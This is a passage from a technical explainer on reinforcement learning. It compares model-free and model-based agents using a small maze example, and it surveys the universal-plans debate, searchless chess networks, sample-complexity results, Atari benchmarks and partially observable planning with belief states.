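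Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so the agent doesn't need to choose actions by their values. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after a run the agent changes them by η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s) for each action a it took in a state s. G is the discounted reward that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction that makes the action more likely. Actions followed by more reward than the baseline become more probable, and those followed by less become less probable. For example, an agent might go left or right at J with equal probability, using a single parameter and a logistic curve. Going left earns a discounted reward of 0.9, while a detour to R1 and back earns 0.729. If the baseline is halfway between these and the step size is 1, one run that goes left raises the probability of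 left from 50% to about 51%. The agent becomes more likely to go left without learning where left leads.

### When the exit moves

After the Q-learner's five runs, somebody moves the exit from L2 to R2 and gives the new position to both the Q-learner and a planner. The planner changes the goal in its model, searches again and finds the route up, up, up, right, right before taking a step. The Q-learner can't use this information because its table stores only the values it learned with the exit at L2, not the exit's position.

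The Q-learner therefore goes up the corridor and left to L2, where it finds no reward, and Q(L1,left) drops to 0. It then tries other actions until it happens to return to J. Q(J,left) is still 0.9, so moving from L1 to J raises Q(L1,right) to 0.81. At J the agent goes left again, because it has never tried the other actions there and their values are still 0. When it reaches L1, the action with the highest value is to go right.

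If the agent always picks the action with the highest value, it will go back and forth between J and L1 forever. Each round trip multiplies the two false values by 0.81, so they shrink but never reach 0. An occasional random move would get the agent out of this loop. Even then, it needs two successful runs into the right arm before the reward at R2 affects its values at J. The first run gives R1 a value, and the second passes that value back to J.

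In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw distinguishes the two kinds of agent by what they store. A planner stores the layout and the rewards separately, so it can change either and recompute. An agent without a model stores values that each combine the two into a single number, so it can't adjust them directly when the goal changes. Daw relates this to experiments on rats that press a lever for food. Extensively trained rats may keep pressing for food they no longer want, as if from habit. In other conditions, rats take account of the change, which suggests that they also represent what the lever produces.

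An agent that acts without a model can still cope with a moving exit if the exit's position is part of its observation. Suppose a sign at S gives the position and the agent remembers it. Training on both versions would produce a policy that goes left or right as required, but the policy would not help with an exit in C1 unless its training had covered that case or one similar enough to generalise from.

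### Storing where actions lead

The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between stored values and a model. It records which states the agent can expect to visit after an action, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. For each state s, action a and later state s', the agent stores M(s,a,s'), the expected number of visits to s', with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. The value of an action is then a weighted sum:

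Q(s,a) = Σ_s' M(s,a,s') r(s')

where r(s') is the reward for entering s'.

Suppose the agent learned its table while tossing a coin at J, walking to the end of whichever arm it entered and stopping there. For J, it would have:

| Action at J | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a reward of 1 at L2, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0. When the exit moves, the agent only has to move the 1 in its list of rewards from L2 to R2. Going right is then immediately worth 0.9, without any search or relearning.

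The table depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. An agent that had always gone left would have only zeros for R2, and the new reward would not change its choice. The coin also affects the value of S, which is 0.328, half the correct figure, because the agent went the wrong way half the time.

A change in the layout is a more serious problem for the successor representation. Suppose the exit is back at L2 and a tunnel opens that leads left from S straight to it. A planner only has to change its model's prediction for "left" at S, and a new search finds the one-move route. The successor representation doesn't record single steps separately. Its row for "left" at S describes what followed when that move hit a wall, and the agent has to go through the tunnel to correct it. The row for "down" at C1, which leads to S, takes further experience to correct.

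### The dispute over universal plans

If a planner can derive reactions in advance, an agent could perhaps store one for every situation and never plan again. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed to do this automatically. The planner receives a goal and descriptions of the available actions, but no starting state. It produces a "universal plan" that specifies a reaction for each anticipated situation, so the agent can carry on after an accident or sabotage. In the maze, the rule "up in the corridor, left everywhere else" is a universal plan. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, describes the planner's rules as advice to a program that could usually choose an action without them, though the action might come too late or be seriously wrong.

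In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be far too large. The argument is a matter of counting:

1. A robot with n on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ different situations.
2. If its only decision is whether to act or wait, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible universal plans, since each situation allows either choice.
3. A circuit of g logic gates can be wired in only a limited number of ways, at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + 1).
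4. For the circuits to cover all the plans, g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

Almost all universal plans need more than 30,000 gates with 20 sensors, and about 15 billion with 40. Allowing the robot to choose slightly different actions doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the simplest possible decision.

Ginsberg's example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. Chess seemed worse, because moving one piece one square can change which move is best. Ginsberg accepted that stored reactions suit fast tasks such as video games, and that an agent can prepare for likely events. But he argued that an agent has to be able to stop and think when it faces something unexpected.

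Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument proves too much. It applies to any arbitrary function of many inputs, so it would also make vision impossible, given the number of pixels in an image. Useful tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Chapman demonstrated this with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of blocks using a few movable markers to keep track of places in the scene:

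1. It marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and reads the letter.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that.
3. It removes whatever is on top of the second block, piece by piece.
4. It puts the block on the new stack.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the process, or stops if there is nothing there.

Blockhead's decision circuit has 152 gates and no model of the world. Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in every one. Blockhead never represents most details of an arrangement because they are irrelevant to the next step.

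Blockhead also relies on a visual system outside those 152 gates, which finds blocks and moves markers on request. In Chapman's program, this system read the blocks' positions from a database instead of an image. Ginsberg had already complained about an earlier solution whose sensors reported how much of the word was finished. Blockhead's visual operations are more general than those sensors, except for letter recognition. Chapman also conceded that many tasks require plans, and that Pengi, a similar program for playing a video game, couldn't deal with some kinds of new situation.

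*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) offers a different defence, treating stored reactions as a cache that uses more memory to save time when the agent has to act. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) separates plans that cover every situation from those that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. Ginsberg's objection applies mainly to the first kind.

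In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) later proved that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, runs fast and always reaches the goal if the goal is reachable. "Small" and "fast" mean that memory and time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the complexity classes in a certain hierarchy are all distinct, which most computer scientists believe.

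The proof encodes logic puzzles as planning problems. The starting state describes the puzzle, while the actions and the goal depend only on the number of variables. A small, fast universal plan would then solve every puzzle of a given size, which would cause the collapse. The problem becomes easy if the plan doesn't have to be both small and fast. An enormous table can give a quick answer in any state, and a small planner can compute a new plan at every step if it has enough time. The planner must find the shortest plan each time, or it might keep switching a light on and off without getting closer to the goal.

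Chapman and Ginsberg were therefore both right, but about different problems. The theorem rules out a compact set of reactions for planning problems in general, but particular tasks may have one, as copying blocks does. The theorem also does not rule out reactions that are usually good but sometimes wrong.

### How far can reactions go?

Brooks made a broader claim than Schoppers, since he meant his robots to be a route to intelligence in general. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agrees that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning if the creature's perception is tuned to what matters for the task. A lamp above the exit, visible from the junction, would let a purely reactive agent choose the correct arm. But Kirsh argues that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. Without a lamp or some other cue at J, the agent needs knowledge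 that its current observation can't provide.

Brooks's position was less extreme than some critics assumed. In the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, Jordanous (2020) quotes his later reply that he had rejected traditional AI's schemes for representing the world but had never argued for doing without representation entirely. Representations can also arise without anyone designing them, and a 2025 theorem suggests that agents able to pursue many long-term goals must have learned some form of model.

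### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of stored reactions because Ginsberg singled it out as hopeless, and because no table could list all its positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that Google DeepMind trained to play without searching. The team took 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each, which gave 15 billion action values. The 270-million-parameter network learned to predict those values, and it plays by picking the legal move with the highest predicted value.

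Miłosz and colleagues report that this network's rating is much higher against people than against other chess programs. It plays at grandmaster level against people, and it solved puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 2,867, including positions it had not seen in training. Still, Ginsberg's argument would not lead one to expect a fixed calculation to play nearly this well.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) improved on this result by training networks on the same data but spreading each target value over a range of neighbouring values instead of using a single category. On 10,000 puzzles, this closed the gap to a version of AlphaZero that searched with 400 simulations. The original network had beaten AlphaZero only when AlphaZero didn't search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that its network recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely,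 and found the only move that saved the draw.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. The network's policy plays at grandmaster level without search, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested another searchless network on positions unlike those in its training data and found evidence of compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. This ability would help explain how a network can respond sensibly to positions it has not stored.

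These networks still got their skill from search. The Stockfish evaluations in DeepMind's training data would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute, and Leela's network learned from games in which the program searched before each move. Both are closer to Schoppers's cache than to an agent that learned from reward alone. They also can't do better by spending more effort, an ability Ginsberg considered essential to thinking. A searchless network does the same amount of work for each move it evaluates, however hard the position, while Braun's program played better the more it searched.

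## What each approach must know and how much experience it needs

A planner already has a map, so it can adapt to a moved exit without taking a step. An agent that learns values or a policy directly can start without a map, but it has to learn from rewards what the map would have shown. Whether an agent with a model needs more memory and less experience, as is usually thought, depends on the environment.

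### How much there is to store

In an environment with n states and m actions, a full table of transition probabilities has n × n × m entries and a table of action values has n × m. For a grid of 100 × 100 cells with four moves, the sizes are:

| What the agent stores | Entries | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| One action for each state | n | 10,000 |
| Action values for one exit | n × m | 40,000 |
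| Deterministic model | n × m | 40,000 |
| Model of a slippery floor, where a move can end in at most five cells | 5 × n × m | 200,000 |
| Full table of transition probabilities | n × n × m | 400 million |
| Successor representation | n × n × m | 400 million |
| Action values for every possible exit | n × n × m | 400 million |

At four bytes per entry, 40,000 entries take 160 kilobytes and 400 million take 1.6 gigabytes. But nearly all the entries in the full table are zeros, because each move can reach only nearby cells. An agent that stores only those cells for each move has a much smaller model.

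A model takes less memory than stored action values when the exit could be anywhere. A table of action values is correct for only one exit, so preparing for all 10,000 positions takes 10,000 tables. The deterministic model still has 40,000 entries, plus the current exit's position. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that learning without a model usually takes less memory, but that an agent can often reuse a learned model for new tasks without collecting more data.

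### When the rules are simpler than good behaviour

Few interesting environments are small enough to fit in a table, so agents use neural networks instead. It then matters how complicated a function the network has to represent. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but DeepMind's network that plays without search used 270 million parameters to represent good play.

A betting game shows how a short rule can require complicated behaviour. The agent sees a number x between 0 and 1 and bets on whether it will be above or below one half after doubling ten times. Whenever the number reaches 1 or more, it loses its whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The model is one line of arithmetic, but the correct bet depends on the eleventh binary digit of x, so it switches 2,047 times as x goes from 0 to 1. With twenty doublings, it switches about two million times. A planner can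 find the correct bet just by applying the rule repeatedly and checking the result.

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen even when the state is a single number. In their examples, the transition function consists of a few straight lines, while the complexity of the best policy grows exponentially with the number of future steps that matter. They suspect that many real tasks are similar. A network with enough layers could handle the betting game by doubling x layer after layer, but it would then do much of the planner's calculation internally.

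Feng and Zhong (2023) obtain a stronger separation in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning via the Lens of Representation Complexity*. Like Jonsson and colleagues in their proof about universal plans, they turn logic puzzles into environments. A small, shallow circuit can represent the transitions and rewards, but finding the best action is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe means it has no fast general solution. In another family of environments, the model and the best policy are simple and only the value function is complex.

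These results concern specially constructed environments, and it's easy to find tasks where the policy is the simplest part. A thermostat needs only two numbers to turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, whereas a model that predicted the house's temperature would have to account for the weather, the insulation and people opening windows.

### Proved limits on experience

Theorists often compare the two approaches by letting the agent ask a simulator for the result of any action in any state. This setting removes the problem of reaching a state before trying something there. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple model-based method for it, with rewards between 0 and 1:

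1. Draw the same number of samples for every state and action.
2. Count how often each next state came up.
3. Plan as if those frequencies were the true probabilities.

To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in every state, the method needs a total number of samples on the order of

n m / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Plain Q-learning needs on the order of

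n m / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples to estimate the action values to within ε. The extra factor, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100.

Chen and colleagues give an example with only four states and two actions in which Q-learning with standard learning rates can't avoid the extra factor. A common explanation for this slowness is that each update uses the maximum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.9, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger estimate averages 0.95. Q-learning then passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

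Not every model-free method shares this weakness of plain Q-learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that variance reduction, which makes the updates less noisy, can close the gap. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such methods can match the best rate in all cases and still save memory. The comparison also looked different in 2006, when Strehl and colleagues proved that a variant of Q-learning makes a number of poor choices roughly proportional to n × m while it explores. The best bound for a model-based method at the time was proportional to n × n × m.

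The model-based result is surprising because it holds even when the model is very inaccurate. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 1,000 samples per state and action, before constants and logarithms. On the large grid, each state and action has 10,000 transition probabilities, and in a general environment all of them might be above zero, so 1,000 samples are too few to estimate them well. But planning mainly depends on the average value of the next state. The error in that average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the values, not on how many next states are possible, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country.

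Using a model can save much more experience when the agent knows the general form of the transition function in advance. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a standard control problem in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise. The agent can fit the weights and compute the value of a policy from them, or it can learn the value directly. With large amounts of data, fitting the weights takes fewer samples, by a factor that can be at least as large as the number of state variables. Intuitively, a robot with 20 state variables provides 20 numbers for fitting the model at every step, but only one reward for learning the value. In a simple family of examples, Tu and Recht find that fitting a model also takes fewer samples than policy-gradient learning.

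Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-based agent can need exponentially less experience than a broad class of model-free algorithms. The result concerns environments with many state variables, each of which depends on only a few others. A building with 30 doors, each open or closed, has about a billion states. If the next position of each door depends on three doors, 30 tables with eight entries each describe the effect of an action. An agent that knows which doors affect which can learn those tables from a manageable amount of experience. The value of a state may still depend on all 30 doors together. In some environments with this structure, the number of runs the model-free algorithms need grows exponentially with the length of a run. The class covers algorithms that use an observation only by evaluating candidate value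 functions or policies on it.

The theorems therefore support very large data savings from models only when the agent knows in advance that its environment has simple parts. Without any known structure, the best model-based methods need less data than plain Q-learning, but better versions of Q-learning can remove that advantage.

### Two hours of Atari

*Learning to Play* (2026) gives the common argument that an agent with a model should need less experience because it can keep using what it has learned about transitions, provided its predictions are good. In this argument, an agent without a model uses each sample once and discards it. The simplest form of Q-learning does this, but an agent without a model can also store its past moves and keep learning from them, which researchers call experience replay.

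In the eight-cell maze, the Q-learner needed five runs, or 25 moves, to pass the exit's value back to the start. If it had stored the five moves of its first run and replayed them in reverse order, all five values would have been in place after that run. Replay would have saved 20 real moves without requiring the learner to predict anything.

Much of the debate over replay and models has centred on the Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. An agent gets 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. Researchers rescale scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The games don't require difficult exploration or much memory, so the benchmark mainly measures how much an agent can learn from little data.

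Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learned to predict a game's next screens and practised inside those predictions. It beat the leading agents that learned without a model. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) replied that replay, or learning again from stored moves, should do at least as well if an agent uses its model only to generate extra moves from situations it has already seen. They adjusted Rainbow, a successor to DQN, to learn more from its stored moves, and it used the limited data better than SimPLe did.

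A stored move is always a correct record of what happened, while a model can be wrong. But a good model can predict what would have happened after an action the agent never tried, which replaying stored moves can't do. This advantage matters more if the agent uses its model to search among alternatives, as EfficientZero does. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero. Its mean score across the games was 194.3% of human performance, and its median was 109.0%.

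Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer et al., 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached superhuman performance without search. BBF uses a larger network than earlier agents of its kind and periodically resets part of it to prevent overfitting. It works best with eight updates from replay for every step of play, 32 times as many as DQN, which makes one update every four steps.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested how far more computation can take this approach. To limit costs, they ran every agent with two updates per step. They also used the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that a few easy games can't dominate:

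| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Computation relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 72% | 14.03 |
| Five BBF networks that average their values | 195 million | 96% | 8.11 |

The wider network probably overfitted the small amount of data. Averaging five networks made the value estimates less noisy. The resulting agent beat ordinary BBF in 15 of the 26 games with the same two hours of play, but it used about eight times as much computation.

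Agents with learned models vary even more in training time. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), trains its policy on sequences that its model predicts. It handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. On Atari 100k, its mean score is above human level, but its median score is only about half of human level. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), training DreamerV3 on one game takes 4 to 4.5 hours on a single graphics card, while DIAMOND, whose model generates detailed images, takes 145 to 150 hours on the same card.

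Atari 100k therefore doesn't show that an agent needs a model to learn from little data. It also doesn't show that prediction is useless, because BBF's training includes predicting its own internal representations of future states. These predictions help the network learn which features of the screen matter, but BBF never uses them to compare actions.

### The same data with and without search

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto et al., 2025) introduced MR.Q, which uses prediction in a similar way. Its network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and learns to predict from that list the reward and the representation of the next state. A value function and a policy learn from the network's representations. When MR.Q acts, it follows the policy without using the predictions.

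This design makes it possible to test search separately from model learning. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared MR.Q with SimbaV2, another agent that doesn't search, and with several planners. Each agent had a million steps per task on more than 50 simulated control tasks, from standard walking robots (Gym) and a mixed collection of bodies (DMC) to humanoid robots with and without hands. The average final scores were:

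| Agent | Searches when acting | Gym | DMC | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | Yes | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
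| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Gym scores are scaled so that an older agent that doesn't search would score 1. The other columns use a different scale, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

Among the agents that existed before the study, those without search scored far higher than the planners on Gym and about the same as the best planners on DMC. Planners scored highest on the humanoid tasks, but that comparison is less even because MR.Q and SimbaV2 repeated each action for two steps, while most of the planners chose a new action at every step.

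Adding search to MR.Q made it much worse on Gym and DMC, although its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that usually benefits from search. Chang and colleagues trace the problem to the value function. Using search to compute the value of every stored move during training would take too much computation, so the value function learns the values of the policy's actions. Search then chooses other actions, whose values it tends to overestimate. This bias resembles the one that slows down plain Q-learning. MRS.Q, the team's own agent, reduces it by training ten value functions and always using the lowest of their estimates. With this and a few smaller changes, search helped on three of the four sets of tasks, although the gain on Gym was small.

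Even a perfect model doesn't guarantee good plans. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead into a trap. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through three steps, but only about a one in ten million chance of finding one that gets through ten. An agent with the correct values would pick the right action every time without searching.

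Search also takes a lot of computation. To choose one action, MRS.Q runs 512 three-step sequences through its model in each of six rounds, which makes about 9,200 predictions, whereas MR.Q evaluates its policy once.

### When a model does save experience

A model is most likely to help when the environment's dynamics are simple, as in the theorems on linear control and on states made of separate parts. Atari is fairly favourable in this respect because every task in Atari 100k is deterministic, as *JEDI* (2026) points out. The paper's agent, also called JEDI, uses a learned model too, and it consistently outperformed DreamerV3 in three games where each action lasted a random number of frames. The choice of model may therefore matter more when the results of actions are uncertain.

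A model is also more useful when real trials are expensive. Zhu notes that many real environments are hard to reset and have no accurate simulator. If a robot acts ten times a second, a million steps take about 28 continuous hours, not counting falls, repairs and supervision. Thousands of predictions per action may then be worthwhile, even if they would be wasteful in a video game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that model-based methods do best when experience is scarce or expensive. However, an agent without a model can also use extra computation, through replay and larger networks, so a fair comparison has to give both agents the same amount.

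The advantage of having a model is clearest when the agent can use it for many goals. After the first task, the agent can train a new policy inside its model, without further experience of the real environment. This training still takes computing time. For Pong, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* puts it at about two and a half hours inside DreamerV3's model and 260 to 280 hours inside DIAMOND's.

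Sharing a model across different environments saves less experience. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model for all 26 Atari games. The model reached 110.4% of human performance and took half the storage of STORM, which learns each game separately and reached 114.2%. It still needed 100,000 steps in every game, because knowing the rules of one game reveals little about the rules of another.

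A learned model can replace further experience only in the parts of an environment that the agent has already explored, or in parts that work similarly.

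## Acting when the state is only partly visible

Most theorems about how much experience an agent needs assume that it can see the whole state, but real agents often can't. A planner can work with probabilities instead of a known state, and a controller that ignores the past often fails when something important is hidden. Patsantzis claims, however, that hidden information matters far more for model-based agents than for controllers, because a model-based agent has to know the state of its environment before it can plan, while a controller can act on whatever its sensors report. This would be a good reason to give up planning if planners did need to know the state.

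### A maze with a hidden exit

Suppose the exit is equally likely to be at L2 or R2. The agent can see which cell it is in, but it can't see the exit until it gets there. A signal at S points left or right and is correct 80% of the time. The agent can't see the signal from any other cell, including the junction. The run ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm, and it succeeds only if the exit is there.

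The state now consists of the agent's cell and the arm that holds the exit, which makes 16 states instead of eight. At J, the agent's sensors give the same reading whether the exit is on the left or the right.

This makes the maze a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its observation function, O(o|s',a), gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s'. Under O, the signal at S points left with probability 0.8 if the exit is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right.

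A reactive controller without memory can't use the signal, because the signal is out of sight by the time the controller has to choose an arm. Whether it always goes left, always goes right or chooses at random, it succeeds half the time. One bit of memory raises this to 80%, because a finite-state controller can store which way the signal pointed and use that to choose an arm.

### Updating a belief

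A planner can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard rule for updating it. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s' is

b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ_s P(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b)

The sum is the predicted probability of s' after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

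The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the exit is on the left. If the signal points left, the belief rises to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Suppose the agent stays at S for another step by walking into the wall, and sees a second, independent signal. If that also points left, the belief rises to 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94. If it points right, the belief returns to 0.5. Walking up the corridor doesn't change the belief, because the exit stays where it is and the agent sees no more signals.

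An agent can also learn from what it fails to see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra describe a row of four cells with the goal in the third. The other three look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. Its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. If the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief rises to 0.74.

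A correctly updated belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its future. The agent can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable decision process, and the best policy for that process is also the best policy for the original problem. This lets a planner work without knowing the state, but it needs a model of its sensors as well as of its environment, and it has to search among infinitely many beliefs.

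### Planning to find out

Searching among beliefs has a useful side effect, which is that the planner can work out when to gather information. Suppose the agent starts at J instead of S, so it hasn't seen the signal. It earns 1 for reaching the exit, with γ = 0.99. If b is its belief that the exit is on the left, three of its possible plans have these values:

| Plan at J | Value | If b = 0.5 | If b = 0.8 |
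|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.99 b | 0.495 | 0.792 |
| Go right | 0.99 (1 − b) | 0.495 | 0.198 |
| Go down to S, then follow the signal | 0.8 × 0.99⁷ | 0.746 | 0.746 |

With b = 0.5, going back to look at the signal is worth the six extra moves. Of these three plans, it is the best whenever b is between about 0.25 and 0.75. The same calculation covers looking at the signal and moving towards the exit, so the planner needs no separate rule for when to gather information. A planner that assumed the most likely state was the true one would never go back, because the exit would always appear to be two moves away.

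If the agent is at S and has already seen one signal, waiting for exactly one more doesn't raise its success rate. The two signals agree 68% of the time, which gives a 94% chance of success, and disagree 32% of the time, which gives a 50% chance, so the average is still 80%. Following the majority of three signals would raise the success rate to about 90%.

A longer plan has to allow for every observation the agent might make. Kaelbling and colleagues represent such a plan as a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for each possible observation that leads to the next action. With four actions and two possible observations after each, there are 4 trees of one step, 64 of two, 16,384 of three and more than a billion of four. Most of these aren't the best choice for any belief, so a planner can discard them early, but in some problems far too many remain.

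### How hard the problem gets

The difficulty depends on what the agent can see and on how it counts future rewards:

| Problem | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| Fully visible state | Takes polynomial time |
| No observations, fixed number of steps | NP-complete |
| Partial observations, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Partial observations, no time limit, discounted rewards | An algorithm can get as close as required to the best value, but may take far too long |
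| Partial observations, no time limit, no discounting | No algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every case |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved the results in the second and third rows. Earlier researchers had found polynomial-time methods for the first. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the last two. Discounting helps because it makes distant rewards count for so little that the planner can ignore them. Without discounting, no algorithm, however fast the computer, can reliably tell a problem in which the best policy reaches the goal more than two thirds of the time from one in which it does so less than one third of the time.

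These are worst cases, and Fijalkow and colleagues identify a large class of problems that avoids the last one. In this class, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. An algorithm can then approximate the best probability of reaching the goal as closely as required. The maze with a hidden exit belongs to this class even if the floor is slippery, because the agent always sees which cell it is in and the exit doesn't move. The slippery maze would not belong if C1 and C2 also looked identical, because an agent that tried to move up from C1 and saw the same view again couldn't tell whether it had moved.

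Reactive controllers face this difficulty too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent probably can't always carry out the best policy with reasonable time and memory, even if its designers had unlimited time to prepare. This resembles the theorem by Jonsson and colleagues that some planning problems have no universal plan that is both small and fast. Designers can settle for the best policy of a limited size, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding one is probably easier than finding the best policy overall. The search is still intractable in the worst case, and the best small policy may be much worse than the best large one.

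### When different states look alike

An agent that learns without a model usually treats each observation as if it were a state, so it learns one value or response for all the states that look the same.

This does no harm if those states call for the same action. With the exit fixed at L2, an agent that can't tell L1 from R1 should go left in both. But when the right actions differ, the loss can be as large as one likes. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with two states that look identical. In one state, action A earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state. There, action B earns the same reward and moves the agent back. A wrong action costs as much as a right one earns, and leaves the agent where it is. With rewards of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

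| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
| A or B at random | 0 on average |
| A and B in turn | 8 at worst |
| The right action every time, which requires seeing the state | 10 |

Acting at random beats any fixed response because it gets the agent out of a state where that response is wrong. Alternating between responses is much better, but the agent has to remember what it did last. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand would multiply the gaps between these strategies by a thousand.

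Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best fixed rule for responding to each observation is NP-hard. Even the best such rule can perform very poorly. Kaelbling (1996) mentions an example in which an agent trying to reach a printer would take infinitely many steps on average under any fixed rule.

States that look alike also distort what an agent learns. Suppose an agent in the maze always goes left at J and estimates the value of each observation with one-step updates like those of Q-learning. With γ = 0.9, the true value at S is 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.525 when the signal points left and 0.131 when it points right. But the agent moves to C1 in both cases and its update uses only the value of C1, so it learns the same value, 0.328, for both signals. Singh and colleagues give a similar example and note that an agent can avoid the error by waiting until the end of each run and averaging the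 total rewards. The agent would still need memory to use the signal at J.

Q-learning also loses one of its main advantages when the state is only partly visible. When the agent sees the full state, the values it learns don't depend on how it explored, as long as it tried every action in every state often enough. If several states look alike, the learned value of their shared observation is an average over those states, weighted by how often the agent was in each during training, so exploring differently can produce different values.

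### What memory has to hold

Recurrent neural networks let an agent learn a memory instead of relying on a designed one. The network keeps a list of numbers, which it updates at every step using their previous values and the new observation. Training adjusts this update along with the policy, so the network can learn what to remember.

In the maze, a single number is enough. The agent can start with k = 0, add 1 whenever the signal points left and subtract 1 whenever it points right. The correct belief that the exit is on the left is then

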